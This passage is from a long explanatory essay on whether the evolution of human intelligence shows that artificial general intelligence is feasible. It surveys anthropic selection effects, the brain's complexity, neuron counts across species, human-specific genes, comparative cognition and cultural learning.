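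Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up but not their room number. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that their number is 10 or lower, they should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would have such a number after heads but only 1 person in 100 would after tails. With the Self-Indication Assumption added, they should start by considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that their number is 10 or lower then brings the odds back to even.

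Applied to the planets, the rules give these results:

| Way of reasoning | Easy hypothesis | Hard hypothesis | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a random planet: chance that it has intelligent life | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ to 1 for easy |
| Self-Sampling: share of intelligent observers whose planet produced intelligence | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Self-Indication: number of planets with observers | 10²⁰ | 100 | 10¹⁸ to 1 for easy |

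The Self-Indication Assumption therefore restores the evolutionary argument at full strength, but it does so almost regardless of other evidence. Someone who had good biological reasons to think the hard hypothesis a billion times as likely as the easy one would still have to conclude, just from existing, that the easy one was a billion times as likely as the hard one. Even more strangely, anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain that they live in one.

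The Self-Sampling Assumption has problems too. Its results depend on which observers are included in the group, and it leads to the doomsday argument, according to which there will probably not be many more humans, because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early among all humans who ever live. Since neither rule is established, it makes sense to look for biological evidence that would count even if the Self-Sampling Assumption were correct.

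### Clever animals and the timing of evolution

Any observers will find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but other lineages on their planet may not have. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat independently evolved animal intelligence as better evidence than human evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so octopuses evolved their large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

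This counts against the idea that evolving a crow's abilities from a worm's nervous system takes extraordinary luck. It leaves open other possibilities, three of which Shulman lists in slides hosted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The step from the intelligence of a chimp, crow or octopus to that of a human may be hard. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, which evolved only by great luck.

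Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. This might suggest that the last step towards it is hard, but the same could happen if the step was easy and the first species to take it prevented others from following. Humans may have done this, since they have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Suppose intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. Intelligence would then never evolve on most planets. The economist Robin Hanson compares the planets where it does evolve to people who manage to pick several locks by trial and error within an hour. For these people, a lock that normally takes a hundred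 hours takes about as long as one that normally takes one hour, because anyone slower ran out of time.

In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. So among planets that complete all *n* steps within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of these planets would finish that early. With a hundred steps, the share would be about 2 in 10 billion. Under this model, it is therefore very unlikely that human intelligence required hundreds of hard steps.

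But we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard each step was. Two steps, each with a 1 in 10 billion chance, would give the 1 in 10²⁰ of the hard hypothesis. On planets where intelligence evolved, the timing would look the same as if the two steps had been much easier but still unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter even used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare because it probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets have. He reasoned that if it usually took much less than four billion years, most observers would be on younger planets. It would also be a coincidence if the time it usually takes nearly matched the lifetime of the Sun.

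Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports line 2, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it perhaps moderate support. They concede that, without the Self-Indication Assumption, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats their conclusion and cites octopuses, corvids and elephants as unbiased evidence.

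The animals are useful evidence for engineers because they show that at least some of the steps after the first nervous systems were not hard. Engineers build computers out of silicon, so it doesn't matter to them whether earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, took great luck.

### Could engineers repeat the search?

Line 3 depends on the assumption that what was manageable for evolution is manageable for engineers. One defense of this assumption is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They would simulate a population of creatures, test them, keep the best, vary those and repeat.

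Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of brains if engineers copied nature closely. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per simulated second. Simulating 10²⁵ such neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second. Simpler and more detailed neuron models gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and a century of progress at the pace of the time would not have closed the gap.

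Engineers would not have to copy nature so closely. Much of evolution's selection acted on immune systems, digestion and other things that a computer does not need, and it often worked against intelligence because brains use energy and slow down maturation. An engineer could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to narrow the range. The estimate also covers evolution on only one planet, and if evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, engineers who imitated it might have to repeat the whole process many times.

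Engineers can also look for a method other than evolution, as AI researchers mostly do. Gradient descent, for example, calculates each change, whereas mutations are random. But the evolutionary argument doesn't show how much better human methods are. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about engineers needs its own evidence, and that enough optimism would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

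### Birds and planes

Engineers matched nature at flight by using a different method. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo used this example to answer people who think the brain's complexity shows that powerful AI must be far away. He was writing about "transformative AI", which would change the world profoundly but need not match people at everything.

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who lists differences between birds and flying machines. The sceptic points out that birds flap while the machines have propellers and fixed wings, that air may move through feathers in ways that matter, and that nobody knows how birds soar for long distances without flapping. All of this could be true without preventing an aeroplane from flying. Kokotajlo thinks that many lists of differences between brains and artificial neural networks have the same weakness.

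His main point is that brains would be complex and mysterious even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI, because evolution favoured complexity for other reasons. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution favoured clever ways of saving space. A childhood ten times longer would expose the young to more accidents and predators, so evolution favoured built-in instincts. Much of the brain's complexity may steer animals towards survival and reproduction rather than contribute to ability.

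Shulman and Bostrom apply the same kind of reasoning to human existence, but this argument is directed at pessimists. If the brain would look complex whether transformative AI was easy or hard, its complexity is not evidence for either. Kokotajlo gives it slightly more weight, calling it "almost zero evidence". If brains were certain to be complex when AI was hard and 90 percent likely to be complex when it was easy, seeing a complex brain would move even odds only to 10 to 9 in favor of AI being hard.

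Kokotajlo also offers some evidence that progress in a few "key variables" can matter more than understanding. He and a research assistant plotted the power-to-weight ratio of historical engines by date and marked the ratio for bird muscle on the same chart. Engines improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo infers that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first but not in which decade. He suggests that the key variables in AI are the size of a network and how long it trains. The corresponding milestone would be enough computing power to train a network as big as a human brain for a human lifetime.

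The graph is weaker evidence than its neat crossing suggests. Kokotajlo already knew when people first flew when he chose the variable, and he looked up the Wright brothers' engine before collecting the rest of the data. The data are incomplete, many early figures are for whole locomotives, and the bird level comes from one species. He himself calls the case of flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other technologies with counterparts in nature.

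Readers of the essay suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The stars prove that sustained fusion is possible, and physicists have known for decades which variables matter, mainly temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. The two cases suggest that an existence proof and a list of key variables are sometimes, but not always, enough to predict success within a few years.

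Another reader noted that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be the easier problem. The preemption argument weakens this reply, because a technological species might well stop others from becoming its rivals, while an early flying animal does not stop others from evolving flight.

In the essay, Kokotajlo described a simple craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to argue that powerful engines make clever design unnecessary. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft stable, and he conceded the error. More power would have made it easier for the craft to leave the ground, but someone would still have had to work out how to control it.

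Kokotajlo accepts that some differences between brains and neural networks could count against transformative AI arriving soon. He argues that a missing feature does so only if it is probably necessary for transformative AI and engineers are unlikely to find a way to supply it soon after they have large enough networks. His example is learning from little data. An AI that learned much more slowly than people might be useless for running a company, because the world would change before it had enough experience. The objection would be serious if larger networks would not fix this and decades of research had failed to. He was not convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the control of aircraft. Sutskever complained in 2025 that models still generalise much worse than people, which suggests that this difference deserves more attention than most.

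### Building a brain's equal without understanding brains

If Kokotajlo is right, engineers can ignore most of what makes brains complicated. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that building a brain-like system is much easier than understanding the brain. To understand even a worm's nervous system completely, researchers would have to work out which of its countless chemical quirks help the worm survive and which are accidents. Engineers who want to build an intelligent machine only need to know how people do things like learn languages and write programs.

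Cochlear implants support the idea up to a point, since they turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve without reproducing the biology of the inner ear. But their designers knew what the ear takes in and roughly what it sends out, and the user's brain still has to understand the speech. Nobody has a comparable description of the parts of the brain that reason. Byrnes makes a good case that engineers can leave out many biological details, but they still have to discover which ones are necessary.

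In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the essential part of the brain is fairly simple. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. He adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. A brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, and recording a single bit about each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. This supports Brette's point that the genome contains no map of the brain. The genome must instead supply something more compact that guides growth and learning, and most of the detail must come from elsewhere.

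As an argument that engineers will find the design easy, however, this has several weaknesses:

- The genome does not build a brain by itself. A living cell reads it, and the chemistry of a growing embryo does much of the work. "Bake a cake" is a complete instruction for a cook but would be useless to a machine that knew nothing about kitchens. The length of the genome leaves out everything that its reader supplies.
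- Learning takes place in an environment. A child has a body, senses and years of practice in a world full of regularities, and other people answer its questions. The genome does not contain that information, but the finished brain depends on it.
- Culture supplies many of the abilities that people most want to reproduce. Byrnes notes that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Yet people with much the same genome lived for perhaps 300,000 years, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Science and rockets came from knowledge that many generations had built up.
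- A short design can be hard to find. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs just 1,000 bits long, and nobody could try them all.

Byrnes answers some of these objections. A machine can learn from people's books and conversations, so engineers do not have to put culture into the initial design. Other animals live in the same physical world as people and never invent science, so the environment alone cannot explain why people do. He accepts that simple things can be hard to discover, and compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that might have an elegant proof nobody has found. The genome argument therefore gives some reason to think that a compact learning method exists, but it is a poor guide to how long it will take to find one.

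### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

If simple designs can be hard to find, perhaps a search for human-like intelligence is hopeless even with unlimited data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove something close to this. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they allow that a machine equal to people is possible in principle. But they deny that anyone can make one in practice by learning from data.

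They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free, unbiased examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible actions would be human-like in a given situation, chance is 1 percent, and her program has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. She does not have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success is not negligible.

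The theorem is that this problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the situations. The difference matters a great deal. If describing a situation takes 100 bits, a method that needs 100³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes about 10³⁰. (Like most results of this type, the theorem relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that certain standard problems have no fast solution.)

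The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. They know that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they have to say which is true.

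Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all failed, probably none exists. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

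Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual use but proves enormously different from people when tested rigorously. They say this would also hold for future methods, and that it contradicts the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Dr. Ingenia's problem, as described, concerns data on human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on almost any data, including the artificial examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Nobody has shown that those examples resemble human behaviour, so a method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still be useless on them.

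To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step would still hold, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial. The existence of a few unlearnable datasets does not show that a particular dataset is unlearnable.

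Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Photographs have regularities, and people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods succeed when their built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, suit such regularities. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour exactly and show that no workable assumptions suit it. Some human behaviour is hard to learn, such as writing messages encrypted with a secret key, which nobody could learn to predict without the key, but a machine doesn't have to predict those messages to think as well as people.

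Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim that van Rooij and colleagues proved human-level AI infeasible. As he acknowledges, it does not prove that human-level AI is feasible, and learning human behaviour might still be intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that "possible in principle" does not mean "inevitable", and this point does not depend on their theorem.

The existence of people does not by itself refute the theorem either. A child learns human-like behaviour in a few years, but evolution has already supplied suitable biases, and may have produced them by luck. On the hard hypothesis about planets, almost every search for such biases failed. Such a rare success would be compatible with there being no reliable way to find them.

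### The same proof behind opposite forecasts

People can accept the existence of brains as proof that general intelligence is possible and still disagree about nearly everything else. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo used it to defend the view that very large neural networks, trained for long enough, might be most of what is needed. Byrnes uses the same fact to argue that language models are the wrong kind of system. People can start companies and carry out ambitious projects without help from any other kind of intelligence. He thinks language models will never do this, however much their developers enlarge and refine them, and that the brain shows there is a simpler and far more powerful method yet to be discovered.

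Byrnes expects this method to need so little computing that a single consumer graphics card might be enough for training. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks perhaps 30 person-years of work or less would take it well past human ability. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away.

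Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a method. He points out that some ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, were available long before anyone used them, which makes an undiscovered method believable. But what brains can do doesn't show that language models are unable to do the same things in another way. Byrnes would need evidence about language models to show that, and he says in the essay that he will not argue the point there.

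In a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch used a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis to argue that artificial general intelligence must be possible. But he thought researchers had made no progress towards it, because nobody could explain how people create new explanations of the world. He saw this as a philosophical problem that faster computers and more detailed studies of neurons would not solve. Like Byrnes, he thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be extraordinarily good.

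Deutsch wrote before large language models existed, and someone impressed by them may doubt that AI still lacks the idea he thought was missing. Evolution produced people who can create explanations, and it did so without any theory of how they do it. This counts against part of his view, because it shows that such a theory is not always necessary. Deutsch can reply that evolution took billions of years and may have failed on nearly every other planet where it could have succeeded.

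## Do human brains have something that other animals' brains lack?

If human thinking depends on one extraordinarily good idea, as Deutsch supposed, human brains should contain some trace of it that is missing from the brains of animals that never do science. Alternatively, people may just have more of what other primates have. This bears on the third of the five claims, that engineers can match people with today's kind of neural network. If primate brains became human by getting bigger, perhaps artificial networks can reach human ability in the same way.

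### Counting neurons

For years, textbooks said the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes an informal 2007 survey in which most of the senior neuroscientists asked thought these figures were established, but none could name the original source. As far as she could tell, nobody had published a direct estimate of the number of cells in the whole brain.

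She and Roberto Lent had devised a method for counting brain cells, the isotropic fractionator. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers cut the brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They dye the nuclei, mix the liquid evenly, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples. They then use an antibody that marks the nuclei of most neurons to estimate what share of the cells were neurons. Suppose a piece yields 100 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of one ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 200 nuclei. The piece had about 200 million cells, and if the antibody marks 40 percent of the nuclei, about 80 million of them were neurons.

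Using this method, Herculano-Houzel's group found that brain size scales differently with the number of neurons in different kinds of mammal. Across rodent species, brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, while across primates the power is about 1.06. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier, and a primate brain only about 11 times heavier, because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous and primate neurons mostly do not. By these rules, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons in a rodent and 93 billion in a primate. The human brain, at that weight, has about 86 billion. In terms of brain cells, people are therefore "just scaled-up, large primates", as Azevedo (2009) puts it. The human cortex has fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, 16 billion instead of 25 billion.

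| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla (estimated) | about 0.5 kg | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimated) | about 0.4 kg | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara (a rodent) | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
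| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Elephant brains are a problem for the simplest version of the theory. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel had predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that one adult male elephant had three times as many neurons as a person. About 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement, and they may help the elephant use its trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex had only a third as many neurons as a human cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. This view is reasonable, and other researchers had suggested it before, but the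 narrower theory needs new tests because its supporters adopted it after a prediction failed.

Researchers disagree about whether some whales have more cortical neurons than people do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined tissue samples under the microscope and estimated that the pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the largest part of the cortex), more than any other mammal studied, including people. A similar method had given 12.8 billion for the minke whale, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used a different method and found only a quarter as many. They suspect that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue, and they expect a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion, though they have not counted a pilot whale's neurons. If the estimate of 37 billion is right, the number of cortical neurons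 cannot by itself explain what people can do.

The human figures are also less exact than they look. The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with so small a sample, the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion, and a later study of five women gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. So the human brain could depart somewhat from the primate rule without anyone having noticed. It is also unclear how closely neuron counts track ability. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that they make an outstanding contribution to it is ambiguous even among primates.

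The enlarged-primate claim still removes an old reason for thinking the human brain is a biological oddity, since it has roughly as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. But researchers count the cells by grinding up the brain, which destroys its wiring, so the count can't show whether its neurons do something new. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the relative size of different cortical areas and the connections at the front of the brain may also matter.

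### Six million years and a few known genes

Human brains had little time to evolve a complicated new part. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. That seems short for building a complicated part from nothing, but long enough to change how much an existing one grows.

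Geneticists have found several genes that could have done this. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* describes three that only humans have, *ARHGAP11B*, *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2C*, all of which arose from copies of older genes. *ARHGAP11B* appeared about 5 million years ago. Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, estimate that the working human copies of *NOTCH2NL* emerged between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago. These copies keep the cells that produce neurons multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. If every such cell divided once more, the number of neurons would double, which is about the difference between a gorilla's cortex and a person's. Real brains do not grow so neatly, but a small change in timing could still have a large effect. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization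 of the Brain* likewise suggests that the human brain may be large partly because small changes in gene regulation prolonged growth before birth.

Food may explain why other apes did not evolve as many neurons as humans. Herculano-Houzel calculates in *In the Light of Evolution* that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the species. The 60 billion or so that the human lineage added would need an extra 360 kilocalories a day, which a great ape probably could not get from its diet. She thinks cooking may have removed that limit, because it makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy. If so, other apes may have had a brain design that could grow but too little energy to support a larger brain.

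The genetic evidence does not establish that growth was the only change. *SRGAP2C* mainly affects synapses. When scientists gave mice the gene, neurons in the cortex received more connections from other cortical neurons, and the mice learned a touch-based task better. There may also be many relevant differences that nobody has identified. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another ape's, although much of this is repetitive DNA that may do little. In *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, Egyes and Gokhman (2026) write that the genetic changes behind the expansion of the cortex "remain poorly understood".

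### From bigger brains to bigger networks

The AI writer Jacob Cannell draws a much bolder conclusion. Since 2015 he has described the brain as a universal learning machine, meaning that it consists of fairly simple learning circuits, repeated many times, which can learn almost anything given enough capacity and experience. He thinks a mouse brain already has the main components. People have a standard primate brain about three times larger than expected and a longer childhood in which to train it, and neuroscientists who looked for anything more came back with nothing. His argument is roughly:

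1. Human brains differ from other primate brains mainly in size and in how long they learn.
2. So a general learning system could reach human intelligence by growing, once it also had language and culture to learn from.
3. Artificial neural networks are general learning systems too.
4. So they should also reach human ability by growing.

Elephants are an objection to line 2, since they have larger brains than people and no industry. Cannell replies that capacity in the upper regions of the brain matters rather than total size, and he places elephants level with great apes on that measure. The cortical counts are broadly consistent with this. He also concedes that greater size was not quite all that language models needed. When GPT-4 was the leading model, he thought it had a model of the world but still lacked a component for planning, which he expected engineers to supply soon.

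Byrnes holds a variant of this view, in which the special ingredient is the learning procedure of the cortex, which all mammals share. In his view, mice have the ingredient and language models do not, so making a language model larger will not supply it. One objection is that the cortex appears to do much the same job as a language model, building a predictive model of the world. If so, whatever language models lack might be in the older structures beneath the cortex, which help animals choose what to do.

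### Relations, shapes and sentences

Some psychologists reject Cannell's first line. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind. Many animals can tell whether things look alike, but in their view only people can reason about relations regardless of how things look. This lets people see two situations as similar because the things in them play the same roles. For instance, an atom's electrons don't look like planets, but a student can use what they know about planets to understand electrons.

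Penn and his co-authors discuss a test in which an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. Neither choice contains A, so BB is right only because its two shapes match. Baboons had learned a version with 16 icons in each display, but they did worse when the displays had fewer icons. Penn's group took this as a sign that the baboons were judging how varied each display looked. Variety can be measured as entropy, which is zero for identical icons, 4 bits for 16 different ones and only 1 bit for two. An animal that relies on variety will find large displays easier than pairs, whereas the idea of "same" applies equally well to both.

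In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed the test with pairs after being trained only to match items that were themselves alike. This counts against the idea that no other animal can compare things by more than their appearance. It doesn't refute the whole of *Darwin's Mistake*, which is also about more complex relations, such as hidden causes and what others believe.

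Penn and his co-authors also suggested what the ingredient might be. To understand "John loves Mary", a system has to keep track of who loves whom. In LISA, a computer model that Holyoak helped develop, the units for John fire in time with those for the lover, and the units for Mary with those for the loved one. No engineer built this mechanism into GPT-3, but in 2023 Holyoak, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than people on most of their text-based analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT models did much worse when letter puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, while people did about as well as before. So a network can learn at least some relational skill through training, though perhaps a less flexible kind than people have.

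Stanislas Dehaene's group looked for a difference in something simpler than analogy. In a 2021 study led by Mathias Sablé-Meyer, participants saw six four-sided figures and had to pick the odd one out. Five had the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and in the sixth the researchers had moved one corner, always by the same amount. The basic shape ranged from a square to a completely irregular figure. People found the odd one out much more easily when the figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This was true of French adults and kindergarten children, and of adults in Namibia's Himba community who had never been to school. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out, but regular shapes didn't make it easier for them, even after long training.

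The group then compared the results with computer models. Neural networks of a kind commonly used for image recognition reproduced the baboons' pattern of errors. The humans' pattern fitted a model that described each figure by exact properties such as "has parallel sides". Dehaene and his colleagues suggested that people encode even simple shapes in a kind of mental language, and that this may be what sets humans apart from other species.

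Later studies have challenged both parts of that suggestion. Declan Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that large networks with much more extensive training behaved more like people on geometric tasks of this kind. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder found that two carrion crows showed the human-like advantage for regular shapes without any training on those shapes. Two birds are a small sample, but enough to cast doubt on the claim that the effect is unique to people.

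Language is a clearer case, because no other animal is known to combine words without limit as people do. Herbert Terrace's group taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim in the 1970s. His longest recorded utterance had 16 signs and mostly repeated a request for an orange. The bonobo Kanzi did better at understanding. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, most of them new to him and some deliberately odd, and he carried out 72 percent correctly, against 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But Kanzi never learned to speak in full sentences, as the girl later did.

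We cannot tell from a large difference in ability whether a new ingredient in the brain or growth alone produced it. A baboon's cortex has about a fifth as many neurons as a person's, and Herculano-Houzel points out that adding neurons may have effects far out of proportion to their number, perhaps with thresholds beyond which new abilities appear. To find out, researchers would need to identify the mechanism behind an ability such as grammar and check whether smaller brains have it.

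### What a person can do without other people's knowledge

Most of the gap between humans and other animals may come from people learning from each other, rather than from brain size or a special ingredient in the brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are not especially clever on their own, but do so much more than other apes because each generation starts with tools and methods that no individual could have invented.

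Part of his evidence comes from a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right. On social problems, including learning a solution by watching someone else, the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36 percent. An adult would do far better than the children on both sets, but adults have also had many years to learn from others.

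People's knowledge has sometimes changed without a change in their brains. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit visitors from farther south taught them how. Neanderthals are a looser example over a longer timescale. Herculano-Houzel's group estimates from skull sizes that Neanderthals and a related species had 76 to 90 billion neurons, as many as people today, yet they never farmed.

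Henrich uses a simple model to show how sharing could matter more than brilliance. In a population of Geniuses, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of working out some invention. In a population of Butterflies the chance is 1 in 1,000. Anyone who fails can try to learn it from friends, and each friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. Geniuses have one friend each and Butterflies have ten. If *p* is the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, then

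*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*

which gives a *p* of about 0.18. For the Butterflies, the chance that all ten friends fail to pass it on is (1 − 0.5*p*)¹⁰, so

*p* = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5*p*)¹⁰]

and *p* settles at about 0.999. Individually the Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing, but nearly all of them end up with the invention, compared with fewer than one Genius in five. The model leaves out a lot. It treats an invention as something that people can copy whole, for example, and it doesn't show that this is how human history went.

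Culture also needs brains that can absorb it. Nim and Kanzi lived among people from a young age and picked up very little of what people know. Henrich accepts this, and thinks that as useful knowledge accumulated, natural selection favoured larger brains that were better at learning from others. The difference between human brains and other animals' brains might then be modest, such as a strong tendency to copy people closely, which had large effects once there was enough to copy. Cannell also gives culture a large role, saying that a human brain raised by animals would produce only a clever animal.

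### Would the same growth work in a different design?

Even if Cannell is right that people differ from chimpanzees only in size, length of childhood and culture, his third line would still need separate support. Comparing people with chimpanzees reveals only their differences, so it misses anything important that both have. An airliner can carry more passengers than a two-seat plane because it is larger, but a larger bicycle still could not fly. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a language model is more like the bicycle, because it lacks something that people and chimpanzees share and that greater size would not supply.

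Even among mammals, the effect of brain growth depended on the brain's design. A rodent brain scaled up to human weight would have about a seventh as many neurons as a human brain, and almost all of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. So a larger brain helped humans partly because of features that primates already had. The argument applies to artificial networks only if they share whatever made growth effective. Cannell thinks they do, because he believes any general learning procedure will keep improving with size and experience. The neuron counts are equally compatible with Byrnes's view that only the cortex's learning procedure will improve enough.

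The best evidence that such networks benefit from growth comes from the networks themselves and doesn't depend on counting neurons in brains. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, with enough data, prediction error fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduced the error by about 16 percent, and the pattern held over a very wide range of sizes. But this result is about predicting text, and it doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given level of error, or whether it will still lack one that people need.

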